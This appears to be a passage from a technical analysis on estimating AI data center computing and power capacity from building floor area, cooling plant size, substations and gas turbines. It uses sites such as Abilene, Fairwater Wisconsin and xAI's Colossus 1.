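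The main building of xAI's Colossus 1 covers 785,000 square feet. xAI asked the local utility to supply 300 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The table divides this figure by an assumed peak PUE of 1.4. The site also has its own gas turbines, 12 of which appear in an image from October 2025, so its real power per square meter may be higher.

The figures for Ajman come from the developer, Khazna, which announced 20 halls of 5 MW each and a "footprint" of 100,000 m². If the footprint includes ground outside the building, as it may, the power per square meter of building would be higher than 1 kW.

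Fairwater is Microsoft's design for AI data centers. The figures for the Wisconsin site come from county filings, as reported in CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says*. The second building is presumably the one that Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, describes as long, single-story, air-cooled and used for storage and ordinary processors. It has less than half the power per square meter of the GPU building and, although new, gives an idea of what an older air-cooled data center would look like.

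Sources disagree on how much power Fairwater Wisconsin draws. CRN gives a total of 337.6 MW, which is exactly 100 MW more than the sum for the two buildings' halls and could be a typo. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projects around 1 GW per building, though Epoch AI calls this estimate more speculative than its others.

The higher estimate, 1 GW, seems too large for the GPU building in Wisconsin, unless Microsoft has changed the building a great deal since it filed the plans. At 1 GW, even with a peak PUE of 1.2, the building would have over 16 kW of IT power per square meter, including corridors and electrical rooms. Schneider's GB200 hall, which has neither, reaches 14.5 kW. The Fairwater site near Atlanta, which has the same basic design, also points to a lower figure. It has more than a million square feet of floor, according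 to The Wall Street Journal (2025), and 321 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. If both figures refer to the same buildings, the site has at most 3.5 kW per square meter, close to the 3.8 kW from the Wisconsin filings.

Epoch AI once used floor area this way when it rejected its cooling model's estimate of 1.5 GW for the Wisconsin site as unrealistic for a building of that size. The model gave that figure because the group had misidentified the fans.

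The very large data center that Umland and colleagues describe as typical has 5.4 kW of IT power per square meter, more than any building in the table. An analyst who used their figure to estimate IT power from floor area would overestimate an Abilene building's power by a factor of 2.4.

### What fills the rest of the building

The GPU racks at Abilene take up little of the floor. Each building has 103 MW of IT power, which leaves about 90 MW for GPU racks after the 14% overhead for network and storage, enough for about 680 GB200 racks. With their aisles, these racks would fill 2,050 m², less than a twentieth of the building. The complete data hall, with 630 network and storage racks added and 5 m² allowed for every rack, would cover about 6,600 m², or 15% of the building.

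In Schneider's GB200 design, the hall also takes up 15% of the "overall space" of 3,500 m². Schneider doesn't define this term, which may include outdoor equipment. The design's IT power density, 2.1 kW per square meter of overall space, is also close to Abilene's.

Epoch AI gives no breakdown of the Abilene interior, but Schneider's equipment list shows what such a building has to hold. In Schneider's design, power reaches the racks through four parallel chains, each with a main switchboard, two 1.5 MW UPS units and a distribution section. Three chains can carry the whole load if the fourth fails, so the design has 12 MW of UPS capacity for 7.4 MW of computers. Two more chains supply the cooling. Tanks with 57 m³ of water keep the cooling going for five minutes after a power failure, until the chillers and dry coolers restart. With the same volume of water per megawatt, the computers in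 one Abilene building would need about 800 m³.

None of this equipment shrinks when the same power goes into fewer racks. If the hall takes up a share h of the building and its racks become k times as dense, the building shrinks to:

new area / old area = (1 − h) + h/k

With h = 0.15 and k = 5, the result is 0.88, so making racks five times denser makes the building only 12% smaller. Even infinitely dense racks would shrink it by no more than 15%.

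The savings were larger when racks were less dense, because the hall then made up more of the building. At Abilene, the building minus the estimated hall comes to about 370 m² per megawatt of IT power. If that holds elsewhere, then with 5 m² per rack:

building area per MW of IT power = 5,000 / (average rack power in kW) + 370 m²

For 10 kW racks this gives 870 m² per megawatt, more than half of it in the data hall. Going to 50 kW cuts the total by 46%, to 470 m². Another fivefold increase, to 250 kW, cuts it by only 17%, to 390 m².

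For the running example, the formula estimates a building of about 74,000 m² with H100s, 36,000 m² with GB200s and 14,000–17,000 m² with Rubin racks. The building shrinks four- to fivefold between the H100 and Rubin, mostly because more efficient chips need less power.

The 370 m² figure is rough, and other designs can differ a lot. The same calculation for Fairwater's GPU building leaves only about 200 m² per megawatt outside the hall. Much of the difference probably comes from equipment that Microsoft has moved or left out. The chillers and pumps at the Wisconsin site have their own building of 24,400 m². The Atlanta site, which has an unusually reliable grid connection, has no UPS systems or on-site generators for the GPUs, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale*. With its cooling and storage buildings included, the Wisconsin site comes to 2.3 kW per square meter, the same as Abilene.

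Comparing Schneider's two designs could overstate the effect of rack density. The GB200 design uses 41% less space per megawatt overall than the older one, but the halls account for only a quarter of the reduction. The rest is in the supporting space, partly because the newer design is larger and has less spare electrical capacity per megawatt of computers.

### Limits to further shrinkage

The power supply limits each row as well as each rack. A row at Fairwater can draw 1,360 kW, enough for nine racks of 140 kW. A row with the same limit would support only five Rubin racks at 230 kW, so nearly half the positions would stay empty. Replacing nine GB300 racks with five Rubin racks would still nearly double the row's computing capacity, from about 1,640 to 3,180 H100e, if the cooling and supply voltage suited the new racks. The building and its power and cooling plant would look the same from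 above.

Denser racks may not increase the power an existing room can hold. Schneider's older design shows the same 415 m² room with two different AI clusters next to 80 ordinary racks. The room holds 2,010 kW in total with air-cooled AI racks of 40 kW, but 1,864 kW with liquid-cooled ones of 73 kW, because that cluster has only eight of them, plus eight network racks.

Pipes and cables take up space in proportion to the power they serve, even when few racks share that power. In Schneider's GB200 hall, the structure around each 6-foot hot aisle also supports the coolant pipes, network cables and power lines. The Wisconsin site contains 72.6 miles (117 km) of mechanical piping, according to CRN.

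Weight is another constraint. An eight-GPU H100 server weighs 130 kg, according to NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, so a rack with four of them puts over 700 kg on each square meter it covers, not counting the cabinet. Racks with 72 GPUs, cold plates and coolant are heavier. A thick concrete slab on the ground can support this weight more easily than an upper floor. Designers who want racks upstairs need a stronger frame or more space between racks, and the added space uses up some of the floor area the extra story provides.

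AI training also needs large amounts of storage and ordinary processors, which benefit less from the trend to denser GPU racks. At Fairwater, Microsoft put them in a separate building that is more than half the size of the GPU building but has less than a quarter of the power. Counting every large building on the campus as GPU space would overestimate the site's computing capacity.

Builders also leave room for hardware that doesn't exist yet. In its GB200 design, Vertiv advises planning for racks that grow toward 1 MW. A building lasts through several generations of chips, so an owner who expects denser racks has reason to make the electrical rooms and pipe routes larger than the first racks require. A new building may therefore have less power per square meter than it will later.

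So far, the buildings show little sign of getting smaller. Microsoft plans another campus in the same Wisconsin village, with nine data centers, an office and other buildings that total 5.2 million square feet, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. That allows up to 53,000 m² for each data center, slightly more than the existing GPU building. Microsoft apparently prefers to use denser racks and better chips to fit more computing into a building of the same size, rather than to make the building smaller.

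### Two stories and the view from above

The Wisconsin GPU building has two stories to keep the cables short. For InfiniBand networks, a common way to connect GPU servers, NVIDIA's *White Space Infrastructure* recommends at most 50 m of cable between two points. Longer cables add delay and can exceed the range of the transceivers. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* describes how a rack in a two-story hall can connect to racks above or below it as well as to its neighbors.

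On one floor, the number of racks within reach of a cable grows with the square of the cable's length. Splitting the same racks across two floors halves the area each floor needs, so horizontal distances shrink by a factor of √2, or about 30%. The vertical run between floors adds back a few meters. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* lists the difficulties of a two-story design, including routing cables and coolant pipes and supporting the weight of the upper floor.

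From directly overhead, a satellite sees only the roof:

floor area = roof area × number of stories

The 50,700 m² that county filings give for Fairwater's GPU building must count both floors, so the roof covers only about 25,000 m². Microsoft gives 1.2 million square feet of floor space for the whole site. The GPU, storage and cooling buildings add up to 1.1 million, which leaves about 100,000 for the administration building. If the GPU building's figure covered only one floor, adding the second would bring those three buildings to 1.65 million, more than Microsoft's total for the site.

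The storage building next to it has a slightly larger roof, about 27,000 m². The two buildings look nearly the same size from above, but the GPU building has 4.5 times as much power. It has 7.7 kW per square meter of roof, compared with 1.6 kW for the storage building. The GPU building's second story accounts for a factor of two in this difference, and its denser equipment accounts for another factor of 2.4. An analyst who assumed the GPU building had one story and applied Abilene's 2.3 kW per square meter would estimate 58 MW instead of 194 MW.

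The length of a building's shadow gives its height, but tall data halls make it hard to infer the number of floors from height alone. Building permits are more reliable, and the Wisconsin filings describe the GPU building as two-story. Images taken during construction can also show the upper floor being built, but once that floor is in place, it hides any traces of the planned rack rows on the floor below.

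## Sizing the outdoor cooling plant

The outdoor plant for the running example has to reject about 145 MW of heat with H100s, 83 MW with GB200s or 34–41 MW with Rubin racks, plus a few percent more from the UPS and other electrical equipment. The amount of equipment needed depends on the type of plant, the coolant temperature and the weather.

### How each type works

In a cooling tower, warm water falls as spray while a fan draws outside air up through it (Masanet, *Estimating data center water use*, 2026). Some of the water evaporates, cooling the rest, which collects at the bottom for reuse. Evaporation can cool the water below the air temperature, down toward the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. In dry places, the wet-bulb temperature is far below the air temperature. *When Does Adiabatic Cooling Outperform Dry Cooling?* (Mokkapati and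 Das, 2026) uses a design temperature of 38.8 °C for El Paso, Texas. The air there exceeds that temperature for only 0.4% of the year, and the matching wet-bulb temperature is 17.4 °C.

A dry cooler's fans blow outside air across finned coils that carry the liquid. On El Paso's design day, a dry cooler couldn't cool its liquid below 38.8 °C. In hot weather, a dry plant may need larger coils, faster fans, warmer coolant or help from a chiller, according to Data Center Frontier's *Tech Explainer*. An adiabatic cooler is a dry cooler that sprays mist into the incoming air on hot days to cool it before it reaches the coils.

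A chiller's compressor makes a refrigerant hotter than the outside air, so the refrigerant can release its heat even on the hottest day. A water-cooled chiller passes this heat to a loop of water, which carries it to a separate outdoor unit, normally a cooling tower. One large water-cooled chiller can handle 15–20 MW, according to *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025).

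According to Epoch AI, one building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The air-cooled chillers at Abilene have 24 small fans each, and dry coolers can look much like these chillers. Large fans are not a reliable sign of evaporative cooling, since those at Fairwater Wisconsin are 6.1 m across, larger than Omaha's, but the plant evaporates no water.

### What decides the choice

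Masanet lists the local climate, the amount of heat, the space available and the cost of energy and water as factors in cooling. Microsoft cools many of its data centers with outside air alone when the temperature stays below 29 °C. In Georgia, this works for about 85% of the year, and the company uses evaporative cooling for the hottest 55 days or so. Where water is scarce, it uses air-cooled chillers.

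Parker writes that Nvidia puts the water use of a conventional plant with cooling towers at about 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year. That is about 1.1 liters per kWh, so the GB200 version of the running example would need about 820,000 m³ of water a year at full load. Southern Nevada has restricted this kind of evaporative cooling in new data centers, according to Mokkapati and Das.

Warm coolant can make chillers unnecessary, according to *Integrated design principles* from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. In *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026) simulated liquid-cooled data centers with weather data from 57 cities. In every climate zone, an evaporative plant could run without chillers at least 99.5% of the time if the coolant entered the racks at 33 °C, while a dry plant needed coolant at 49 °C.

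At 45 °C, the limit for Nvidia's Rubin racks, dry cooling meets the same 99.5% standard on 77.2% of the world's land, compared with 71.0% at 40 °C. Land area is a rough guide, because it counts empty tundra the same as places where companies build data centers. A site that meets the standard can still need another way to stay cool for up to 44 hours a year.

An operator whose racks can take 45 °C coolant may still run them cooler, because warmer coolant makes the servers draw more power. Zhang and colleagues found that the coolant temperature that gives the lowest PUE doesn't always give the lowest total energy use. They take 30 °C as typical of current practice.

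### The airflow a dry cooler needs

The heat balance is the same as for a rack, with the outdoor air now warming up as it crosses the coils:

airflow = heat / (air density × heat capacity × temperature rise)

Air has a density of about 1.2 kg/m³ and a heat capacity of about 1.0 kJ per kilogram per °C. To reject 100 MW by warming the air 10 °C, the fans have to move 100,000 / (1.2 × 1.0 × 10), or about 8,300 m³ of air per second. If the air crosses the coils at 3 m/s, a moderate speed that keeps fan power down, the coils need a face area of about 2,800 m², or 28 m² per megawatt.

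This is the area of the coils, not the ground they stand on. Manufacturers often set the coils upright or in a V to save ground, but the units also need open space around them to draw in air. Units that are too close together draw in each other's warm exhaust, which has the same effect as a hotter day.

The designer can't choose the temperature rise freely, because the air can't leave the coils hotter than the liquid that enters them. Rubin's coolant leaves the racks at about 55 °C and has to return at 45 °C or below. It first passes its heat to the building's water in a CDU, and this step costs a few degrees. In Trane's *High-Efficiency Cooling for the 1GW AI Factory*, a reference design from a maker of cooling equipment, the building's water is 4 °C cooler than the coolant at both ends of the CDU. At that difference, water reaches the dry cooler at 51 °C and has to leave it at 41 °C. If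 the air leaves the coils 5 °C cooler than the incoming water:

air temperature rise = 46 °C − outside temperature

The possible rise increases by one degree for each extra degree of difference between the coolant and the outdoor air. The table shows the result for 100 MW, with a second case in which the coolant enters the racks at 35 °C and leaves at 45 °C.

| Outside air | Air temperature rise, 45 °C coolant | Airflow, 45 °C coolant | Coil face, 45 °C coolant | Coil face, 35 °C coolant |
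|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 26 °C | 3,200 m³/s | 1,100 m² | 1,700 m² |
| 25 °C | 21 °C | 4,000 m³/s | 1,300 m² | 2,500 m² |
| 30 °C | 16 °C | 5,200 m³/s | 1,700 m² | Needs a chiller |
| 36 °C | 10 °C | 8,300 m³/s | 2,800 m² | Needs a chiller |
| 40 °C | – | – | Needs a chiller | Needs a chiller |

On a 25 °C day, the warmer coolant cuts the coil face by almost half. The round figure of a 10 °C rise is roughly the worst case that dry coolers can handle alone, because at 36 °C outside the water leaves only 5 °C warmer than the air. Masanet gives 5 °C as a rule of thumb for how close a dry cooler can bring the water to the air temperature, and calculates that 45 °C coolant works in air of up to 40 °C if there is no CDU between the racks and the dry cooler. With the more cautious 11 °C that Becker and colleagues assume, the 36 °C limit would fall to 30 °C.

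The table understates the effect of hot weather. At 30 °C outside, the water is on average 7.6 °C warmer than the air along the coils, but at 36 °C it is only 5 °C warmer. The coils then need about 50% more surface, which makes them deeper as well as wider. Altitude also increases the airflow needed. Trane's design is for Albuquerque, New Mexico, at 1,619 m, where the air is about 18% less dense than at sea level, so the fans have to move about a fifth more air by volume.

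### How weather changes the number of units

Mokkapati and Das sized dry coolers for a 10 MW data center where water has to leave the coolers at 41.7 °C, close to the 41 °C in the Rubin calculation. In El Paso, the data center needs 8 units for a design day of 36.3 °C, 9 for 37.6 °C and 11 for 38.8 °C. The air is hotter than these temperatures for about 175, 88 and 35 hours a year, so the last three units are needed only for about the hottest 175 hours.

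In Las Vegas, where the design temperature is 40.5 °C, the plant would need about 20 dry coolers, which Mokkapati and Das treat as impractical. In Phoenix, the design temperature of 44.0 °C is above the target water temperature, so no number of dry coolers would be enough.

These figures come from software owned by Nimbus, the cooling company Mokkapati works for. Nimbus hasn't disclosed the software's details, so the exact unit counts deserve some caution. But the steep rise near the limit follows from the heat balance, so it doesn't depend on the software.

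An owner who wants to save electricity may install more units than the heat requires. Over a year in El Paso, nine units would use 646 MWh of electricity and eight would use 841 MWh, because with fewer units each must move more air, and fan power rises steeply with airflow.

### A chiller plant can have fewer boxes

Trane's reference design for Nvidia racks supplies coolant at 30 °C in outdoor air of up to 40 °C. Dry coolers can't cool below the air temperature, so the design uses air-cooled chillers. In each block, liquid cooling removes 102.4 MW of heat and air cooling removes 13.7 MW. Each chiller handles 2.93 MW on the liquid side or 2.75 MW on the air side, so a block needs 35 chillers for liquid cooling and 5 for air cooling, not counting spares.

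At the El Paso ratio, the same 102.4 MW would take 82 to 113 dry coolers, even with the warmer coolant. The two kinds of unit may differ in size, so the dry plant may not cover three times as much ground. But a chiller can be more compact in a hot place because its refrigerant can be much hotter than the racks' coolant. The air can then warm up more as it passes, so the fans need to move less of it.

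The drawback of chillers is that they use more electricity than dry coolers. If a chiller moves 4.5 units of heat per unit of electricity, as Becker and colleagues assume, removing 102 MW of heat takes 23 MW of power on the hottest day. Under their assumption for dry coolers, the fans would use less than 5 MW.

The number of chillers needed to remove the same amount of heat also varies. Trane offers a choice between running each chiller at up to 850 tons of cooling (3.0 MW), which keeps the plant small, and limiting it to 730 tons (2.6 MW), which saves electricity but requires 16% more chillers. Spraying water into the incoming air on hot days would reduce the number needed.

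xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis has a mixed plant. Bontigui and Patel (2026), in *From Tokens to Burgers*, put it at about 130 dry coolers and 135 adiabatic units for 400 MW of IT power, or 1.5 MW per unit. This is more than Mokkapati and Das's 0.9 to 1.25 MW per dry cooler, perhaps because half of the units can use water or because the units are larger.

### What kind of plant Fairwater has

Descriptions of the cooling plant at Fairwater Wisconsin can seem contradictory to readers who expect water-cooled chillers to come with evaporative towers. Microsoft writes that the site has the second-largest water-cooled chiller plant in the world. The same post says that hot water flows to cooling "fins" on each side of the data center, where 172 twenty-foot (6.1 m) fans cool it without evaporation. Epoch AI calls the outdoor equipment air-cooled condensers.

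The site can have water-cooled chillers and still be a dry plant overall. The chillers would stand indoors, in the separate cooling building, and water would carry their heat to large dry coolers instead of cooling towers.

A drone flight in August 2026 supports this reading. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) reports warm coils around the fans and warm pipes bringing fluid to them. GlobalSpec's *Zero-water cooling for data centers* says Microsoft's waterless design, which it planned to pilot at this site, has "economizing chillers" that run with warmer water than before. An economizer lets outside air do some or all of the cooling in cool weather, so the compressors are probably off for much of the year in Wisconsin.

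Strictly, an air-cooled condenser is a set of coils that turns vapor back into liquid. Microsoft describes hot water in the fins, so "dry cooler" seems the better name. What matters most for estimating capacity is that the fans don't belong to cooling towers. Epoch AI's rejected 1.5 GW estimate assumed that they did.

### How much power the Fairwater fans serve

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) estimates 369 MW of IT power for the part of the site now in operation, far less than the 1 GW per building that Epoch AI projected in 2025. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* (2025) reports that state filings put the first phase's peak demand near 400 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.2, that is about 333 MW of IT power, close to the 337.6 MW that CRN reported, so CRN's figure may not be a typo.

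The lower figures are harder to explain. County filings list 194.4 MW of data hall capacity for the GPU building and 43.2 MW for the storage building, or about 238 MW in total. SynMax lists only 114 MW. Its 42 MW for the storage building roughly matches the county's figure, but its 72 MW for the hall that the large fans serve is far below the county's figure for the GPU building.

Airflow provides a rough check. Each fan covers 29 m², so all 172 cover about 5,000 m². If the air warms by 10 °C, removing 72 MW of heat takes 6,000 m³ of air per second, which would pass through the fans at an average of 1.2 m/s. For 194 MW, the average speed would be 3.2 m/s. Microsoft writes that over 90% of the site's capacity uses this cooling system, and 90% of Epoch AI's 369 MW is about 332 MW, which would require 5.5 m/s.

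Large fans normally move air at several meters per second, so the 72 MW figure would mean that Microsoft bought several times as many fans as it needed. That figure may cover only the first stage of the hall. This check doesn't establish whether the county's figure or Epoch AI's is right, because a cautious designer could have chosen slow fans to save electricity or leave room for growth. The filings on peak demand support the higher figure.

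### Fan area per megawatt

The 14 tower fans at the Omaha building cover 333 m². Epoch AI's cooling model gives these towers a capacity of 210.5 MW, or 1.6 m² of fan area per megawatt. A permit lists a flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to almost the same capacity using the industry's standard conversion.

However, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page estimates only 79 MW of IT power per building, so the towers appear to have 2.7 times the capacity the computers need. Spare towers and design margins could explain some of this.

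The airflow is again a reason for caution about the 210.5 MW figure. Air that enters a tower at a wet-bulb temperature of 25 °C and leaves saturated at 32 °C takes up about 38 kJ per cubic meter, compared with 12 kJ for dry air that warms by 10 °C. To reject 210.5 MW under these conditions, the air would have to pass through the fans at about 17 m/s, which seems very fast for a cooling tower. For 79 MW it would be about 6 m/s. Hotter water would lower both speeds. The permit might instead cover the towers of more than one building, but that wouldn't explain why the cooling model gave the same capacity.

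| Site | Power figure | Fan area | Fan area per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha, one building | 210.5 MW, cooling capacity | 333 m² | 1.6 m² |
| Omaha, one building | 79 MW, IT power | 333 m² | 4.2 m² |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 MW, IT power (Epoch AI) | 5,000 m² | 14 m² |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 238 MW, data hall capacity (county filings) | 5,000 m² | 21 m² |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 114 MW, both halls (SynMax) | 5,000 m² | 44 m² |

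Per megawatt of IT power, Fairwater's dry cooling plant is a little over three times as large as Omaha's. This is the expected ratio, since a cubic meter of air carries about three times as much heat out of a cooling tower as out of a dry cooler. The published figures of 14 m² for Fairwater and 1.6 m² for Omaha differ by a factor of almost nine because Fairwater's is per megawatt of IT power and Omaha's is per megawatt of cooling capacity.

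The ratio of three is still rough. Epoch AI based its IT power estimate for Omaha partly on the cooling equipment, so the 4.2 m² isn't an independent measurement.

The cooling plant at Fairwater may well cover more ground than the GPU building it cools. The fans take up 6,400 m², counting each as the smallest square that fits around it, and the building with the chillers and pumps has 24,400 m² of floor space. If that building has one story, the plant covers about 31,000 m², while the two-story GPU building covers roughly 25,000 m².

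### Nvidia's claims about chillers and space

Nvidia says that 45 °C coolant can let a data center run without chillers and that liquid cooling takes much less space than air cooling.

The claim about chillers has conditions. Ali Heydari, who directs data center cooling at Nvidia, told Parker that chillers might be needed for perhaps 1% of the year in some climates. Richard Whitmore, head of the cooling company Motivair, said the fully chiller-free design works only in the right location. Both statements agree with the calculations above. Dry coolers are enough at a site where the air never gets much above 30 °C, but not in Phoenix.

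A chiller that runs for 1% of the year still looks as large from above as one that runs every day. The backup chillers can be sized for less than the full load if the dry coolers keep running alongside them. At 39 °C outside, for instance, dry coolers could still cool the water from 51 °C to 44 °C, leaving the chillers only the last 3 of the required 10 degrees of cooling. The site then has a full set of dry coolers plus chillers for about 30% of the heat, so its outdoor plant is larger than with dry coolers alone.

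The big liquid-cooled sites built so far haven't relied on plain dry coolers. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, reports in *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* that the site's closed loop rejects its heat through air-cooled chillers. Fairwater has chillers behind its dry fans, and Colossus 2 sprays water in hot weather. These sites aren't a fair test of Nvidia's claim, which is about Rubin, but they show that liquid cooling in the racks doesn't by itself remove refrigeration from a site.

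The claim about space is well supported indoors. One of Trane's fan walls removes up to 800 kW of heat from the air in a data hall. The H100 version of the running example would need about 180 of them if the hall were fully air-cooled. The GB200 version, in which air removes about a quarter of the heat, would need 26. Rubin racks need none, so the Rubin version would need only six or seven, for its network and storage racks.

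The effect of dry cooling on the size of the outdoor plant depends on the climate and the equipment it replaces. Where summers are mild, 45 °C coolant makes chillers unnecessary and needs only a modest number of dry coolers. In hot climates, the dry coolers may outnumber the chillers they replace. A plant that uses no water needs roughly three times the fan area per megawatt of one with cooling towers, though Nvidia promotes savings in space and water together.

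### The plant for the running example

The next table applies each site's or design's ratio to the cluster of 100,000 H100e. It uses IT power throughout and excludes spare units, except those already at the real sites. There is no figure for H100s with dry and adiabatic units because air-cooled servers need colder water than these units can reliably supply in summer.

| Hardware | IT power | 5.5 m tower fans (Omaha) | 6.1 m dry fans (Fairwater) | Air-cooled chillers (Trane) | Dry and adiabatic units (Colossus 2) |
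|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 145 MW | 26 | 68 | 53 | – |
| GB200 NVL72 | 83 MW | 15 | 39 | 29 | 55 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 34–41 MW | 6–7 | 16–19 | 12–14 | 23–27 |

Within each column, the plant shrinks about fourfold from the H100 to Rubin, as does the power. The type of plant affects its size almost as much as the hardware does. Fairwater's fan area per megawatt would be lower if the site has spare capacity, so the dry-fan column is more likely to be too high than too low.

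With dry coolers and a 10 °C rise, the GB200 cluster would need about 2,300 m² of coil face and the Rubin cluster 950–1,140 m². The Rubin cluster would need only 590–710 m² at a site where the hottest design day is 30 °C instead of 36 °C.

Floor area falls much faster than heat, so the outdoor coils go from having less area than the GPU racks to having more. At 28 m² of coil per megawatt, the H100 cluster's coils would have less than half the area of its GPU racks and their aisles (9,400 m²), while the Rubin cluster's coils would have at least twice the area of its GPU racks (470 m²).

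An analyst can't identify the hardware from the number of large fans without also knowing whether the plant evaporates water. A GB200 cluster with cooling towers would have about 15 large fans. A Rubin cluster with dry coolers and equal computing capacity would have 16–19, though it would draw at most half as much power.

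## Sizing the substation, the generators and the whole site

The substation has to supply the whole facility's power, which is IT power times peak PUE. Rack density affects neither, so for a given amount of compute, only more efficient chips or a lower peak PUE reduce the load.

PUE affects the site's power demand less than the choice of hardware does. The GB200 version of the running example, with 83 MW of IT power, needs 116 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4 and 100 MW at 1.2, which is 14% less. Replacing the GB200s with Rubin racks at the same PUE would cut the power needed by more than half.

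### Transformers, spares and clearances

Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), voltage multiplied by current. In an alternating-current system the two are slightly out of step, so a transformer delivers fewer megawatts than its rating. With a power factor of 0.95, a reasonable assumption for a data center, an 84 MVA transformer delivers about 80 MW. Utilities normally add at least one spare, so that the site can keep running when a transformer fails:

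number of transformers = (load / megawatts per transformer, rounded up) + 1

The Edsall Substation, planned for a data center campus in Fairfax County, fits this rule. According to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Hearing Examiner's Ruling* (2024), the customer has asked for 176 MW, and the substation will start with four 84 MVA transformers that step 230 kV down to 34.5 kV. Two transformers could deliver only 160 MW, so the load needs three, and the fourth is a spare. The utility also wants the substation to support growing demand in the surrounding area and is leaving room for a fifth transformer. Adding up the four ratings would give 336 MVA, nearly double the data center's load.

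The yard covers 5.0 acres (20,200 m²), or about 115 m² per megawatt of load. Transformers take up only part of this. The rest holds circuit breakers, steel frames where the lines come in, and busbars, the heavy conductors that join the circuits. An ordinary open-air substation uses the air between live parts as insulation, as National Grid's *Substation configuration and build types* explains, so the equipment has to stand well apart. A second busbar, which lets the operator switch circuits to it during a fault or maintenance, takes up more space.

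Substations need wider gaps between equipment at higher voltages, so their yards take up more land. ComEd (2024), the utility for the Chicago area, publishes minimum plot sizes for substations that connect new generators to its grid. A yard that cuts into one transmission line needs 413 by 324 feet (12,400 m²) at 138 kV and 784 by 472 feet (34,400 m²) at 345 kV. With two lines, the plots grow to 21,100 and 66,600 m². None of these sizes depends on megawatts. They don't carry over directly to a data center's substation, but two sites with the same load could have yards of very different sizes because the nearest lines run at different voltages.

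The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes substations from switchyards, which have no transformers because they reroute power without changing its voltage. The capacity of the power lines gives only a loose upper limit on a data center's load. The new lines to Edsall, for example, will be able to carry 1,573 MVA, about nine times the data center's load.

### Gas-insulated and indoor substations

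Some substations are insulated with a gas, traditionally sulfur hexafluoride, instead of air. The gas insulates much better, so live parts can sit close together inside sealed metal enclosures. National Grid describes these substations as smaller but more expensive. ABB, which makes them, says they sometimes take up only a third of the area of older designs. A third of Edsall's ratio for open-air substations would be about 38 m² per megawatt, so an analyst who applied the full ratio to a gas-insulated substation could underestimate its capacity by a factor of three.

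Gas-insulated equipment is often indoors. According to the Federation of American Scientists, utilities in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also put ordinary equipment under a roof to control its temperature, and some transformers are indoors to reduce noise. Near Khazna's site in Ajman, for example, the local utility's power station is a rectangular building with a white roof. Substations in China often look similar. Analysts can't count transformers hidden under a roof, so they have to rely more on utility documents or on images from before the roof was built.

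### The substations at Colossus 1

xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis is a useful test case because the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), has published what the individual substations supply. In May 2025 the site was receiving 8 MW from a substation that was already there and 142 MW from a new one, according to MLGW (2025). xAI had asked for another 150 MW, and a further substation was under construction to supply it.

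The Federation of American Scientists used the site to test whether images can reveal a substation's capacity. In 2024 MLGW marked the plot of the first new substation on a satellite image and gave its future capacity as 150 MW. The later yard is roughly the same size, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which agrees with MLGW's figure.

This was an easy case, though, because the two yards serve the same customer from the same utility's grid, and the analyst knew the capacity of one of them. The 142 MW also looks like a contractual figure (xAI's first 150 MW minus the old substation's 8 MW), so the equipment may be able to carry more.

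The old substation shows why area alone is a poor guide to capacity. MLGW planned in 2024 to raise the capacity of a nearby substation, apparently the same one, to 50 MW for $760,000, according to the Memphis television station WREG. At that price the yard probably didn't grow much, if at all. Yet less than a year later the old substation was supplying only 8 MW. Going from 50 to 150 MW took a new substation and $1.7 million of work on a 161 kV line, according to an earlier MLGW notice.

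A finished substation may also be unused or only partly used. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* page notes that the newest substation looked complete in September 2025 but didn't appear to be connected to the building. By February 2026, red cables ran between them. Abilene's substation looked complete in March 2026, but Epoch AI estimated that the site had only 421 MW of IT power, about half of the 824 MW planned. If the owner sized the substation for the whole campus, it had about twice the capacity that the working buildings needed.

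At Colossus 1, the substations supply 300 MW from the grid, which is less than the site seems to need. Epoch AI estimates 340 MW of IT power, which would require 408 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2 and 476 MW at 1.4. An analyst who used only the substations and assumed a PUE of 1.4 would estimate 214 MW of IT power. The earlier floor-area comparison used this grid-based estimate, so its figure of 2.9 kW of IT power per square meter for Colossus 1 is probably too low. Using 340 MW instead gives about 4.7 kW per square meter.

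Anthropic, which rents the whole site, gives its capacity as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. The grid connection could almost supply 300 MW, but the whole facility, including cooling, seems to need more. Epoch AI counts about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GPUs in GB200 racks. At the power per GPU used for the running example, these would draw about 350 MW before any cooling.

### On-site gas turbines

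On-site gas turbines supply the rest of the power at Colossus 1. They are larger than backup generators and stand in rows, all facing the same way. From above, their exhaust stacks look like circles, with square air filters beside them.

xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. The Federation calls this a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI started removing the extra turbines, and in July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

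The site still had 12 turbines in May 2026, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. The profile identifies a model that generates about 16.5 MW, for a total of 198 MW. With grid power, the site can therefore draw about 498 MW, enough for the 408–476 MW calculated above. The turbines also help xAI reduce its grid consumption when demand is high, as its agreement with the utilities requires.

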